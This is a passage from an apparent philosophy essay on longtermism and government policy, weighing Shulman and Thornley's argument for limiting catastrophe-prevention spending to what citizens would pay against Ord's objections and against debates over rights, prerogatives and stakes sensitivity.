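The need to keep people content in order to stay in power could fade as well. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. If machines did those jobs, a state could survive much greater discontent. Oil wealth does not always lead states to neglect their citizens. Norway, the usual counterexample, was already a strong democracy when it found oil, so its citizens had a say in how the money was used. Drago and Laine want to strengthen democratic institutions and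 to spread AI widely so that people remain economically relevant. A strict longtermist state would support these measures only while they served the far future.

Hadshar also wrote that she did not think she and Cotton-Barratt had meant to endorse the strict frame. They wanted to show that even someone who accepted it should care about near-term needs, and she recalled that valuing those needs for their own sake partly motivated the argument. She finds some aspects of longtermism convincing and thinks that a day a million years from now might matter much more than today, but she also values people's present experiences in themselves.

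In a rich, automated economy, even a small amount of such value could make a great difference. Suppose that machines produce 1,000 units, people produce nothing, and V is 1,000,000, with the same diminishing returns to safety as before. A strict state that gives present welfare no weight spends all 1,000 units on safety, although almost everything after the first 200 is wasted. A society that values a unit of present welfare as much as a unit of future value spends about 115 on safety and leaves 885 for its people. If it gives present welfare only a thousandth of that weight, it still leaves them about 816. The "almost" in the chapter's definition ("almost entirely") might leave room for a weight of that size.

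This generous result depends on a limit to what long-run spending can buy. If a state expected to settle space, each further unit it spent on settlement might support as many future lives as the last. The state would then again leave its people with nothing, as long as a unit spent on settlement was worth more than a unit of weighted present welfare.

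## Citizens' preferences as a limit on government policy

A democratic government that spent everything on the far future would soon lose an election. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley conclude that longtermists should ask governments to spend only what citizens would be willing to pay. When they wrote it, Shulman was an adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Thornley was a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. They think future generations would lose surprisingly little under this limit, because governments now spend far less on preventing disasters than their citizens' own safety would justify.

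### How the longtermist argument overshoots

Shulman and Thornley agree with other longtermists that governments should do more to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. But they object to a common argument for this, that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because so many future people would never exist. Many people reject that premise. Accepting it creates a different problem, because if the loss is big enough, even a tiny cut in the probability of extinction is worth almost any sacrifice by people alive now.

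A government that built its policy on this premise could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that carry even a very small risk. It could build underground colonies, permanently cut off from the world, and train their residents to rebuild civilisation after a disaster. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut spending on whatever does little to reduce existential risk, including state pensions, many kinds of medical care, parks and the arts. Very cautious regulation might also deprive present people of some new cures.

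Shulman and Thornley call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it. They also see clear moral objections to imposing it, but they think it would fail even without those objections, because most citizens would withdraw their support.

### The case from present people's own safety

They turn instead to cost-benefit analysis, which approves a policy when its benefits, valued largely by what citizens would pay for them, exceed its costs. To apply it to a programme that saves lives, a government needs to know how much people will pay for safety. Economists estimate this by asking people or by studying their choices, such as whether they buy smoke alarms and how much more they earn in dangerous jobs than in similar safe ones.

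Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $11.8 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

Shulman and Thornley apply the method to a ten-year American programme. It would pay for better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, and a network called the Nucleic Acid Observatory that would check waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. It would also fund research on AI safety and governance, and measures against nuclear war. The itemised costs total $319.6 billion, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion.

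They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and they expect the programme to lower the probability of one in the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since the world has fewer than nine billion people, an American's chance of dying in such an event is at least 5/9, if everyone faces the same risk. The programme therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. For 330 million Americans, that comes to

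0.00055 × 330,000,000 = 181,500 lives in expectation.

At the lowest official value, $7 million, those lives are worth about $1.27 trillion. Governments discount benefits that arrive later, and Shulman and Thornley assume that all the costs fall at the start and all the benefits come after ten years. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, the benefit is

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion,

which is still well above $400 billion. For an average American, the programme costs about $1,200 and provides safety worth almost $2,000.

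Thornley estimates that about 80 per cent of the years of American life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people already alive in 2025. Their share of the benefit is about $517 billion, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test even if the test ignores benefits to foreigners and people not yet born.

Shulman and Thornley chose most of these figures to make the test hard to pass. They think a cut of 0.5 points is a better estimate. With that cut, the main value of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost. The result is much closer if the benefit is measured in years of healthy life, as health economists often do when they value a treatment. At $100,000 a year, the original 0.1-point cut is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the programme costs. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers often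 cite, the package as a whole would fail the test. Shulman and Thornley reply that this threshold has no principled basis and has not kept up with inflation, and they believe many of the individual measures would pass anyway.

### Which inputs are judgements

Nobody has measured the 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley claim that, in an imagined very large set of possible worlds that fit the evidence, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. On their other figures, it would break even at about one in 1,600, so it would still be worth its cost if it were somewhat less effective than they suppose, but not if it were ten times less effective.

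How plausible the claim is depends on how much risk there is to remove. They take their main estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* and from an interview with him, both from 2020. Ord puts the risk over the next century at 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

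1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17 per cent,

or about 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk stays constant. The programme would have to remove roughly a twentieth of that. If the true figure were 0.2 per cent per decade, the programme would have to remove half of it, which is much harder to believe.

Most of the AI estimates that Shulman and Thornley cite date from 2020 to 2022. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the existential risk from AI at more than 10 per cent by 2070, and the median machine-learning researcher in a 2022 survey put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5 per cent. Shulman and Thornley call the AI figures their most speculative, and AI has changed a great deal since researchers made them. Their newest figures come from the forecasting site Metaculus, whose 2025 forecasts give an 11 per cent chance of thermonuclear war by 2070 and imply a 7.6 per cent chance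 that an engineered pathogen will cut the world's population by at least a tenth by 2100. Both forecasts include events that would kill fewer than five billion people.

Ord's numbers do not quite fit the definition either. His figures for AI and pandemics are for existential catastrophes, which can happen without five billion deaths. AI systems that took permanent control and left most people alive would destroy humanity's potential without causing the deaths that the sum counts. The pandemic figure, by contrast, is probably too low, as Shulman and Thornley point out, because humanity could recover from a pandemic that killed billions.

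The case for the pandemic measures is firmer, and they account for nearly $300 billion of the itemised $320 billion. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad occurs about once a century, the yearly risk is 1 per cent, and cutting it to 0.8 per cent is worth $32 billion a year, while the measures would cost about $30 billion a year. A government that believed the measures would prevent one such pandemic in five could therefore justify most of the programme without estimating the risk of extinction.

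### Ord's doubts about the sum

Ord discussed a draft of the chapter with Thornley online. He liked the project and was sympathetic to the claim that present people's safety justifies substantial spending, but he did not think the argument quite established it.

He pointed out that cost-benefit analysis should apply to each extra dollar and not only to the total. If the best half of the programme provides three-quarters of the risk reduction, then on the cautious figures that half costs $200 billion and is worth about $484 billion, while the other half costs the same and is worth only about $161 billion. The programme as a whole passes the test, but a government that assessed each half separately would fund only the first. It would then do less for the future than the chapter suggests, and its policy would differ more from a longtermist one.

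Thornley agreed that a fuller analysis should deal with this, but replied that the cautious assumptions make the numbers look less favourable than they are, and that each measure would plausibly pass on more reasonable assumptions. After the exchange, he wrote a new paragraph with less conservative estimates. His reply works if the benefit is 20 times the cost, because even the worse half in the example would then be worth ten times what it costs. It therefore depends heavily on the 0.5-point estimate, for which the chapter gives even less argument than for the 0.1-point one.

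Ord also objected that the calculation fails for smaller countries. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and he thought its official value of a statistical life was about a fifth as high, so the same cut in risk would be worth about a twenty-fifth as much to Britain. On the cautious figures, the benefit to Britain alone would be about a fifteenth of the whole programme's cost. Even if the benefit to the United States were 20 times the cost, the benefit to Britain would be only 0.8 times the cost. Britain would not need an observatory on the American scale, but its citizens would still receive only a small part of the benefit to the world.

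Thornley answered that countries could share the costs. Ord replied that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when everyone would gain. Thornley cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, as a hopeful precedent. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, cost-benefit analysis favoured American action even without other countries, and more strongly with them. The precedent therefore supports cooperation in which one large country has reason to act first, but it offers less support to a small country trying to persuade larger ones.

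Ord added that officials tend to distrust a large spending decision that depends on a speculative estimate. Thornley accepted that this was a major problem, but noted that an unbiased guess is as likely to be too low as too high. It is hard to establish that a guess is unbiased when the people making it also favour the programme.

### Discount rates under current American rules

The 7 per cent discount rate comes from Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance to federal agencies on assessing regulations. The National Law Review reports that the 2003 version advised agencies to use both 7 and 3 per cent. In November 2023 OMB replaced these with a rate of 2 per cent that falls gradually to 1.1 per cent for effects in the 2160s. Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the draft had proposed 1.7 per cent. President Trump later ordered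 OMB to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 version. *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, published by the environmental advocacy group EDGI, quotes the order and reports a legal objection to it.

EDGI maintains that experts widely support the 2 per cent rate. But *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, written by one of the experts OMB asked to review the change, reports that most of the reviewers thought the change ill-advised.

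Much of Shulman and Thornley's programme is public spending, for which OMB has separate guidance. Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, withdrew the 2023 version of that guidance too and restored the 1992 version. OMB (2026) published newer discount rates in March, but they are for leasing and cost-effectiveness studies and do not apply to cost-benefit analysis of regulations or public investment.

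The choice of rate makes a modest difference to a ten-year programme and an enormous one to the far future:

| Yearly discount rate | Value of the 0.1-point cut, ten years from now | Present value of $1 million of benefit in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 per cent | $646 billion | about $1,150 |
| 3 per cent | $945 billion | about $52,000 |
| 2 per cent | $1,042 billion | about $138,000 |

The return to the old rules does not undermine Shulman and Thornley's conclusion, because they had already used the highest discount rate. But at 7 per cent, a benefit a century away counts for almost nothing, so a standard analysis would give almost no weight to most of what longtermists care about, even if it included people not yet born.

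### Almost as much safety

Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy limited by citizens' preferences would lower existential risk by almost as much as what they call a strong longtermist policy, which treats the loss of all future generations as overwhelmingly bad.

Part of their reason is that the two policies would begin with much the same measures. Work on AI safety and pandemic prevention is a cheap way to protect people alive now, and many longtermists also rank it among the best ways to protect the future. Governments have done little of either. Shulman and Thornley put American spending on biosecurity at about $3 billion in 2019, and world spending on preventing an AI catastrophe at under $100 million a year, though that figure relies on an estimate for 2020.

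The lists differ most over nuclear war. Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war has a 5 per cent chance of happening this century but only a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying humanity's long-term potential. Someone protecting present people has strong reason to prevent a war that would kill billions, whether or not civilisation would recover. A strong longtermist with the same budget would probably move some of it to reducing risks from AI and pandemics.

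Shulman and Thornley think that this shift, or a larger budget, would make only a small further difference, because of diminishing returns. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade, and an outbreak of that size has a 10 per cent chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1 per cent. Paying biomedical researchers to work more safely would halve the chance of an outbreak, and the Nucleic Acid Observatory would halve the chance that an outbreak ended in catastrophe. Either measure alone would lower the risk to 0.5 per cent. Once the observatory exists, however, safer research would lower the risk only from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent, half the reduction it would achieve alone.

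This seems right for measures that do similar work at different stages. But some measures make each other more useful. Early warning of a new virus is more useful when hospitals have protective equipment in store, and the equipment is more useful when staff know to put it on. If a cost-benefit test approved one and rejected the other, a longtermist government's extra spending might achieve a good deal. Shulman and Thornley do not estimate how much safety their policy would give up. They present a graph comparing different measures but describe the positions on it as provisional.

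### Paying for what mainly helps the future

Shulman and Thornley use the term "pure longtermist goods" for things that make humanity's distant future look brighter while doing little for people alive now. Their main example is a refuge, a large and well-stocked shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. It would save only a tiny share of the people alive at the time, so it looks like poor value for money if the government considers only their safety.

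Citizens may want to pay for policies that don't benefit them personally. Many people care about wilderness they will never visit or about strangers in other countries, and the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argue that these people are worse off when a government ignores such moral commitments. Shulman and Thornley call the amount citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments "altruistic willingness to pay", and they want cost-benefit analysis to include it.

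American officials have already done something similar. When the Department of Justice assessed a rule on access to public buildings, it considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to give access to those who do. It noted that the rule would be worth its cost even if each of these people would pay only pennies. In 1989 a federal appeals court struck down a way of measuring environmental damage because it left out the value people place on simply knowing that pristine places exist.

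A small amount from each person goes a long way. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of the far future, the government could spend

$5 × 330 million = $1.65 billion a year

on pure longtermist goods, which Shulman and Thornley think would build extensive refuges. They want longtermists to raise that figure by persuading people. Surveys about human extinction make them hopeful, as does the rise of environmentalism from a fringe movement to a major cause in about sixty years.

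They also consider whether charities should do this work instead, and answer that many people will contribute only if they know others will too, which a government can ensure. But average willingness to pay can hide a lot of disagreement. If a tenth of Americans were willing to pay $50 a year and everyone else nothing, the average would be $5, but a flat $5 tax would make nine in ten people pay for something they don't want. And if moral commitments count, opposing ones must count too. Someone who thinks it shameful to build shelters for a chosen few would pay to stop them, and an accurate total would subtract that amount.

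### Infeasible or wrong?

Ord also found the phrase "democratically unacceptable" ambiguous between a policy that a government could not sustain and one that it would be wrong to adopt. He strongly rejected any suggestion that arguing on behalf of future people is undemocratic. He said that elected leaders may act on their citizens' ideals as well as their interests, and that people admire leaders who see something the public has not yet seen and persuade the public of it. He gave the ending of slavery as an example.

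Thornley replied that he and Shulman recommend the advocacy, but object to a government going far beyond what its citizens are willing to pay for others' sake. They believe that such a policy is infeasible, but they chose the word "unacceptable" because they also think there would be something wrong with it.

Ord agreed that spending more than citizens would pay is undemocratic in extreme cases, such as halving everyone's income to lower existential risk by one in a million, but he doubted that this held in general. A government that spent $10 million on a safety rule that saved a tenth of a statistical life would be wasting money, but nobody would call the rule undemocratic. Thornley agreed, and suggested that a policy is unacceptable only when its cost exceeds what citizens would pay by both a large multiple and a large amount. This amendment is sensible, but it makes a sharp limit vague.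 A longtermist government could approve many small projects that each cost more than citizens would pay, and citizens might not notice until the total was large.

The two men also disagreed about whether longtermism justifies excessive sacrifices at all. Ord said that a longtermist can value everyone equally, whenever they live, and still accept limits on the sacrifices that a government may force on its citizens. He knew of no serious advocate of the extreme policy and suspected that the chapter was attacking a straw man. In *The Precipice* he proposed that the world raise its spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, from less than 0.001 per cent of its income, with 1 per cent as a possible longer-term target. By comparison, a programme of $400 billion over a decade is about 0.2 per cent of American income a year.

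Thornley accepted that some longtermist arguments do not call for excessive sacrifice, but objected that they give a government no way to decide how much risk reduction it should demand for each $1 billion it spends. Cost-benefit analysis provides a threshold. On the cautious assumptions, $1 billion is well spent if it lowers the probability of a global catastrophe within the decade by about 1.5 in a million. A general rule against excessive sacrifice is less precise, though the cost-benefit figure is only as reliable as the guesses behind it.

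Ord also worried that cost-benefit analysis would bore or repel voters. Thornley explained that the chapter proposes a criterion for policies, and that longtermists may use whatever terms persuade people when arguing for a policy that meets it. For example, a politician could defend a vaccine programme by talking about her great-grandchildren, provided that the programme would be worth its cost even without counting the benefits to them.

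### Can longtermists keep the promise?

Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit themselves "as far as possible" to the policy that citizens' willingness to pay supports, including what citizens would pay for moral reasons. They reject lobbying for more once governments have funded everything that passes the test, and they also reject lobbying for more in private from the start. The commitment covers only politics, so a philanthropist could still build a refuge with her own money.

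One argument for the limit is that longtermists have a moral duty to respect their fellow citizens' preferences. Another is that the limit would be longtermists' side of a bargain. A safer world is in nearly everyone's interest, but campaigning for it takes time and money, and whoever does the work gets only a small share of the benefit. Longtermists are willing to do it. However, other people may keep them out of politics for fear that they would use power to impose heavy burdens, and both present and future people would then lose. A believable promise to keep policy within citizens' preferences would remove that fear.

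Shulman and Thornley compare this with a story in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man stranded in the desert asks a driver for a lift home and offers to pay when they arrive. Once home, he will have no selfish reason to pay, so if he is purely selfish and the driver can tell, the driver leaves him in the desert. The man would do better if he were the kind of person who would pay anyway.

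The longtermist would be very strongly tempted to break her promise. Suppose that spending beyond the limit would lower existential risk by another 0.01 percentage points, far less than the cuts in the pathogen example. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, this would save ten billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive. Someone who decides by expected lives saved would find "almost as much" safety far from enough. Thornley himself, with Greaves and others, defends strong longtermism in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*.

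A person can consistently believe that the far future matters most and that a government may not override its citizens to protect it. Similarly, a judge can think a defendant guilty and still exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally. But a longtermist's promise to respect that limit is only as firm as the moral reason behind it, and Shulman and Thornley do not say how strong that reason is or whether high enough stakes would outweigh it. A longtermist who agrees with Greaves and MacAskill that very high stakes override minor constraints owes her fellow citizens an explanation of why their preferences are not a minor constraint.

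The bargain gives a longtermist a further reason to keep her promise to citizens for as long as she needs other people's cooperation, which in a working democracy may be a very long time. An observatory, for example, needs funding every year, another party may win the next election, and one longtermist's broken promise would hurt the others. The promise is therefore fairly credible while longtermists are a minority whom voters can remove, but that is when citizens need it least. They would need it most if a few longtermists held power that nobody could take back, and the bargain would then give those longtermists no reason to keep it.

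Shulman and Thornley suggest writing the test into executive orders, regulations and law, so that it does not depend on anyone's good character. How well this works depends on which of the three a government uses. McCabe's *EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer* (2026) traces the American requirement to an order that President Reagan issued in 1981. McCabe, a former official of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), objects to the agency's decision in January 2026 to stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing smog and fine particles. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency said that the old figures implied more certainty than was justified and that it would look for other methods. Mondaq adds that the Clean Air Act directs the agency to set pollution rules without weighing industry's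 costs against such figures, so the practice is based on executive orders, not the statute.

These disputes had nothing to do with longtermism, but they show how much an administration can change without a new law. A longtermist administration could do the same in the other direction. If it set the discount rate at zero and valued every possible future life at $7 million, officials could use cost-benefit analysis to justify almost any sacrifice.

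### Whose objective, whose constraint?

For a government that adopts the proposal, citizens' preferences are closer to an objective than a constraint. It approves a programme x if

S(x) + A(x) ≥ C(x),

where S is what citizens would pay for their own safety, A is what they would pay for moral reasons, and C is the cost. The value of the far future does not appear, except through A. If astronomers discovered that humanity could settle a million more worlds, the government would spend no more on refuges unless its citizens cared about the discovery. This is how the proposal avoids overshooting.

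The same test is a constraint for the longtermist who makes the promise. She wants to protect the far future, but she agrees to ask the government only for programmes that pass. If she thinks the stakes are astronomical, she will think that relaxing the constraint even slightly would do a great deal of good. She can honestly get more programmes to pass by changing people's minds, which raises A. But she could also raise A by frightening people with exaggerated risks, and the same programmes would then pass. A promise to respect citizens' preferences therefore needs to include a promise about how one tries to change them.

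The test also relies on inferred preferences, not on what citizens say they want. No one asked Americans whether they would like to spend $400 billion on preventing catastrophes. Economists infer what the programme is worth to them mainly from the wages of people in dangerous jobs, few of whom have considered the risk of catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that most people know little about these risks and that calls to reduce them are unlikely to win much public support. Voters could therefore reject a programme that easily passes the test. Officials who went ahead anyway would be relying on citizens' interests, or on what citizens would want if they were better informed, and would need another reason to think they had the authority to do so.

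The test also does not protect each citizen separately, because it compares totals. If a refuge is worth $1 billion to the public and costs $600 million, it passes, even when most of that cost falls on the few families whose land the government takes. The government can count a farmer's loss as a cost, at the market price of her field. But if she says she will not sell at any price, analysts can only enter a very large cost or treat her answer as a mistake.

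## Rights and personal prerogatives as moral limits

A farmer who won't sell her field at any price poses a problem for cost-benefit analysis, but not for a view that includes moral constraints. On that view, present people's claims limit what may be done for the long-term future because overriding them would be wrong. Even a large benefit to others would not by itself entitle officials to take her field.

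### Which wishes count

Few of the things people want could limit what others may do. Suppose a fund manager secretly gives her clients' savings to pandemic research because she believes it will save a million lives in expectation. Each client can say that she wronged him, even if the research succeeds and every other client is delighted. If he had agreed to the gift, she would not have wronged him.

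A voter who wants lower taxes so that he can take a longer holiday is in a different position. Even if he is right that the tax is too high or that officials waste it, a parliament that raises his taxes slightly to pay for vaccine research does not normally wrong him, any more than it would by spending the money on roads. Nozick would disagree, since he thought taxing people's earnings was on a par with forced labour. Most others who believe in rights think people owe some tax and have a right only to what remains.

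The farmer's claim to her field is somewhere in between. Many legal systems let the state take land for public use if it pays compensation, which suggests that her right to the field is weaker than her right not to be killed. A longtermist who promises to respect present people's preferences therefore has to say which ones. If every wish were a constraint, no policy would be acceptable, because every policy has opponents.

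MacAskill has publicly accepted constraints of this kind. *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism* (Bramble 2023) quotes an August 2022 message in which he rejected the utilitarian idea that the ends always justify the means and endorsed "moral side-constraints (don't violate people's rights!)". Bramble adds that MacAskill also gives extra weight to the interests of people alive now, because people have special reasons to favour those they are close to and to repay those they owe.

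MacAskill's side constraints would stop the fund manager, but they do little for a patient who goes untreated because the government spent the money on refuges. Bramble calls longtermism radical for a similar reason. He accepts that longtermists now mostly recommend policies that many other people support, but he argues that their view would require huge sacrifices if they could predict distant effects better. Those sacrifices might leave people with poor health care, education or food without directly harming anybody. Longtermists can reply that one should follow a good argument even to an unwelcome conclusion, so Bramble bases his case on a different objection, that creating happy people has no value in itself.

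The extra weight that MacAskill gives to people alive now helps the patient, though perhaps not much. On the cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, expected future people outnumber present people by 12,500 to one. Even if each present person counted a hundred times over, together they would have less than 1 per cent of the total weight.

### Permission to live one's own life

A prerogative, unlike a right, permits a person to refuse a sacrifice that would do more good overall. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler made the best-known case for prerogatives in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). People naturally care about their own projects and relationships far more than an impartial observer would. Scheffler argued that morality should reflect this, and should not require people to care about their own lives only as much as would serve the total good.

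His proposal has a simple mathematical form. Let c be what a sacrifice would cost a person, and b how much better the overall outcome would be if she made it. She may refuse as long as

b ≤ M·c,

where M is the extra weight that morality allows her to give her own interests.

Suppose a woman values $100 at a hundred-thousandth of her own life, close to the rate implied by the official American figure of $11.8 million per life. If M, the factor by which she may weight her own interests above other people's, is 10,000, she may keep the $100 unless giving it away would save more than a tenth of a life. Spending it on bednets would save 0.025 lives, so she may decline to buy them. But on Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate, $100 spent on reducing risks from artificial superintelligence saves 100 lives, so she would have to give the money. She could refuse only if M were at least 10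 million. On their main estimate, M would have to be about 10¹⁷, which would also let her refuse almost any other sacrifice.

A prerogative with a fixed multiplier is therefore outweighed when the stakes are high enough, just as a fixed weight is. A cap on the total sacrifice that morality can demand would be a firmer limit. Greaves and MacAskill accept that there may be an absolute cap, but they think it implausible that society today is close to it, and they say the same of most individuals in rich countries. They are surely right about society. Ord estimates that the world spends less than 0.001 per cent of its income on existential risk, so a cap of 1 per cent would let spending rise a thousandfold.

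Prerogatives also protect only the person who would make the sacrifice. They let a donor keep her money, but they give a man with malaria no claim to the bednet he was hoping for. Mogensen argues in *Moral demands and the far future* that utilitarianism seems to imply that duties to improve the long-term future trump any duty to people who are badly off today, although philosophers had long assumed that it requires the rich to help people in extreme poverty. A donor with a prerogative may choose to help the man, but he depends on her choice.

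Scheffler doubted that anyone could justify side constraints, and defended prerogatives without them. The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected that prerogatives without constraints allow too much. If someone may let a stranger die to keep $10,000, and has no special reason to avoid harming people, she may also kill him to get $10,000. Anyone who wants to protect present people from each other therefore needs rights as well as prerogatives.

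### The stakes-sensitivity argument

In a 2021 paper, Greaves and MacAskill argue that people ought to give priority to the far future even if rights and prerogatives are real. Their argument, which they call the stakes-sensitivity argument, has two premises.

1. One ought to choose an option close to the best when three conditions hold: a great deal of value is at stake, no serious side constraint stands in the way, and any prerogatives are comparatively minor.
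2. All three conditions hold in the most important decisions that people face today.

People therefore ought to choose a near-best option in those decisions. If axiological strong longtermism is true, the near-best options are also near-best for the far future, so deontic strong longtermism is true too.

The first premise draws on common reactions to emergencies. In wartime, people think they may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and risk their lives, though nobody could ask this of them in ordinary times. Many people reject Kant's view that one must not lie even to save a friend's life, because it ignores how much is at stake. Greaves and MacAskill also cite the philosopher Thomas Nagel's observation that public morality gives more weight to consequences than private morality does. They suspect this is partly because governments usually decide matters with more at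 stake.

The second premise is most plausible for a donor who has already settled how much to give and is choosing between causes, or for a graduate choosing a career. Neither has to violate anyone's rights to help the far future, and the personal sacrifice may be modest. Greaves and MacAskill call the premise slightly less clear for decisions about how much to give in total, or how much a whole society should spend on the far future. They still think these decisions need not involve any serious side constraint, though the sacrifice could become large.

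The argument therefore applies only where there are no serious constraints, so it does not show that high stakes defeat them. Wilkinson (2023) reads it the same way in *How to neglect the long term*, and says that longtermism does not clash with common non-consequentialist principles in such decisions. If the government cannot build its asteroid shelter without seizing the farmer's field, the first premise implies that officials should take the field if her right is only a minor constraint, but it does not apply if her right is a serious one. The argument's scope depends heavily on what counts as "serious", which Greaves and MacAskill illustrate but do not define.

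They do say their argument would not justify atrocities. Even if the French Revolution led in the long run to a more liberal and democratic world, they deny that this would justify the guillotine. One reason is that absolute or nearly absolute constraints are much more plausible for acts this serious. The other is that some alternative will almost always achieve similar long-term good without the atrocity, just as France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

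Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 draft relied on a bolder premise, that when the stakes are very high, constraints and prerogatives "tend to be outweighed" and people ought simply to do whatever is best. On that premise, a government that could prevent 100 million rights violations by jailing 1,000 innocent critics would have a strong case for jailing them. Greaves and MacAskill focused on prerogatives, however. They claimed that by giving away half her income, a middle-class person in a rich country could do as much good as saving millions of lives. They added that it would be suspiciously convenient if so much good could not outweigh her wish to support her favourite causes.

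In 2025 *The Case for Strong Longtermism* became a chapter of Greaves and colleagues' *Essays on Longtermism*. The narrower premise still seems to be the one in dispute. *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, an online essay responding to another chapter of the book, quotes the premise in its 2021 wording and calls it "extremely modest", because even someone who thinks certain acts are always wrong can accept it.

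### Can high stakes fail to create a duty?

Even this modest premise faces a difficult case. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. The staff can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match that has another hour to run. Many people think the staff should save him no matter how many viewers this would annoy.

Mogensen argues in *Staking Our Future* that, with enough viewers, leaving Jones in pain would still have the better outcome. Sparing many people slightly milder pain would be better than sparing Jones his, and sparing even more people something milder again would be better still. After enough steps, the benefit is sparing an enormous audience the annoyance of missing a match. If each outcome is better than the one before, this last one is better than sparing Jones. But it does not follow that anyone ought to leave Jones in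 pain, so a great deal of value can be at stake without determining what one ought to do.

Mogensen was writing about the 2019 draft, but the case is also a problem for the 2021 premise. Interrupting a broadcast violates nobody's rights, and letting it continue would require no sacrifice from the staff. If the audience is large enough, the premise implies that the staff should leave Jones where he is.

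A typical longtermist project gives each of a vast number of future people only a tiny chance of a large benefit. A critic of longtermism might argue that such chances are as trivial as an hour of football, which would put present people in Jones's position. Mogensen rejects this argument because it would require saving one patient instead of vaccinating a whole population, even if the vaccine would save trillions. Greaves and MacAskill similarly reply that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to do very little for any particular person, but the total at stake might still oblige him to fight. They admit in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, as a donor who turns from bednets to the far future may do.

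Mogensen thinks a different problem matters more. Hiroko has an infection, and if she conceives now, her child will be born blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who can see. If blindness makes a life go less well, as most people assume, it would be better for her to wait. But if she doesn't wait, her child could not complain, because that child would otherwise never have existed.

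Mogensen argues that Hiroko may have no duty to wait. If waiting meant having no child at all, she could permissibly have the blind child. She could also permissibly have no child instead of a sighted one. Anyone who says that she must still choose the sighted child over the blind one needs to explain why, and Mogensen finds none of the usual explanations satisfactory. Raising the stakes does not seem to create a duty either. If Hiroko could face the same choice over and over, the total difference in value would grow without limit, but each choice to conceive now would still be permissible. If Hiroko has no duty to wait, people may have no duty to make distant generations better off, because nearly everything they do to help those generations also changes who will belong to them.

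Greaves and MacAskill reply that Mogensen's argument would also weaken the case for climate policy. Most of the expected harm from climate change will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are. Governments clearly ought to act anyway. Mogensen could answer that governments have other reasons to act, including harm to people already alive, but it is hard to believe those reasons explain the whole duty. In addition, his argument is about making future lives better, so it does not directly address efforts to prevent extinction.

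In the chapter *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best*, Charlotte Unruh denies that people have any general duty to bring about the best outcome. She thinks they should help others often enough, but have some freedom to decide whom to help and how. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* replies with a case in which a man is drowning and a bystander has her finger on a button that would send a robot lifeguard. She could not decently refuse to press it on the grounds that the rescue would do nothing for music, her chosen cause. If a second button would support the arts, and only whichever button she pressed first would work, some people might let her choose the arts over one life, but few would let her choose them over preventing a genocide.

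The example makes it hard to believe that a person's chosen causes can excuse her no matter how high the stakes are. But the essay also suggests that "ought" may describe what a good person would choose when she wants to do more than the minimum, rather than a duty. This reading makes the premise easier to accept and less threatening to present people. A donor who gives to bednets would then fall short of an ideal without wronging anyone, and others would have little reason to force her to do more.

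### When a constraint has a threshold

Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best outcome. Many non-consequentialists accept threshold deontology, which adds that even serious constraints can be overridden when doing so would achieve enough good or prevent enough harm. *Deontology, the paralysis argument, and altruistic longtermism*, an online essay, gives the example of killing one person to save billions. Such choices almost never arise, so in ordinary life a high threshold protects people about as well as an absolute ban.

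The protection looks much weaker if expected future lives count towards the threshold. Suppose that the constraint against killing gives way when a killing would save a million lives in expectation. The reduction in extinction risk needed to reach that number depends on whose lives one counts:

| Lives at stake in extinction | Reduction in risk that saves a million |
|---|---|
| 8 billion (people alive now) | 1 in 8,000 |
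| 10¹⁴ (cautious estimate) | 1 in 100 million |
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 in a quintillion |

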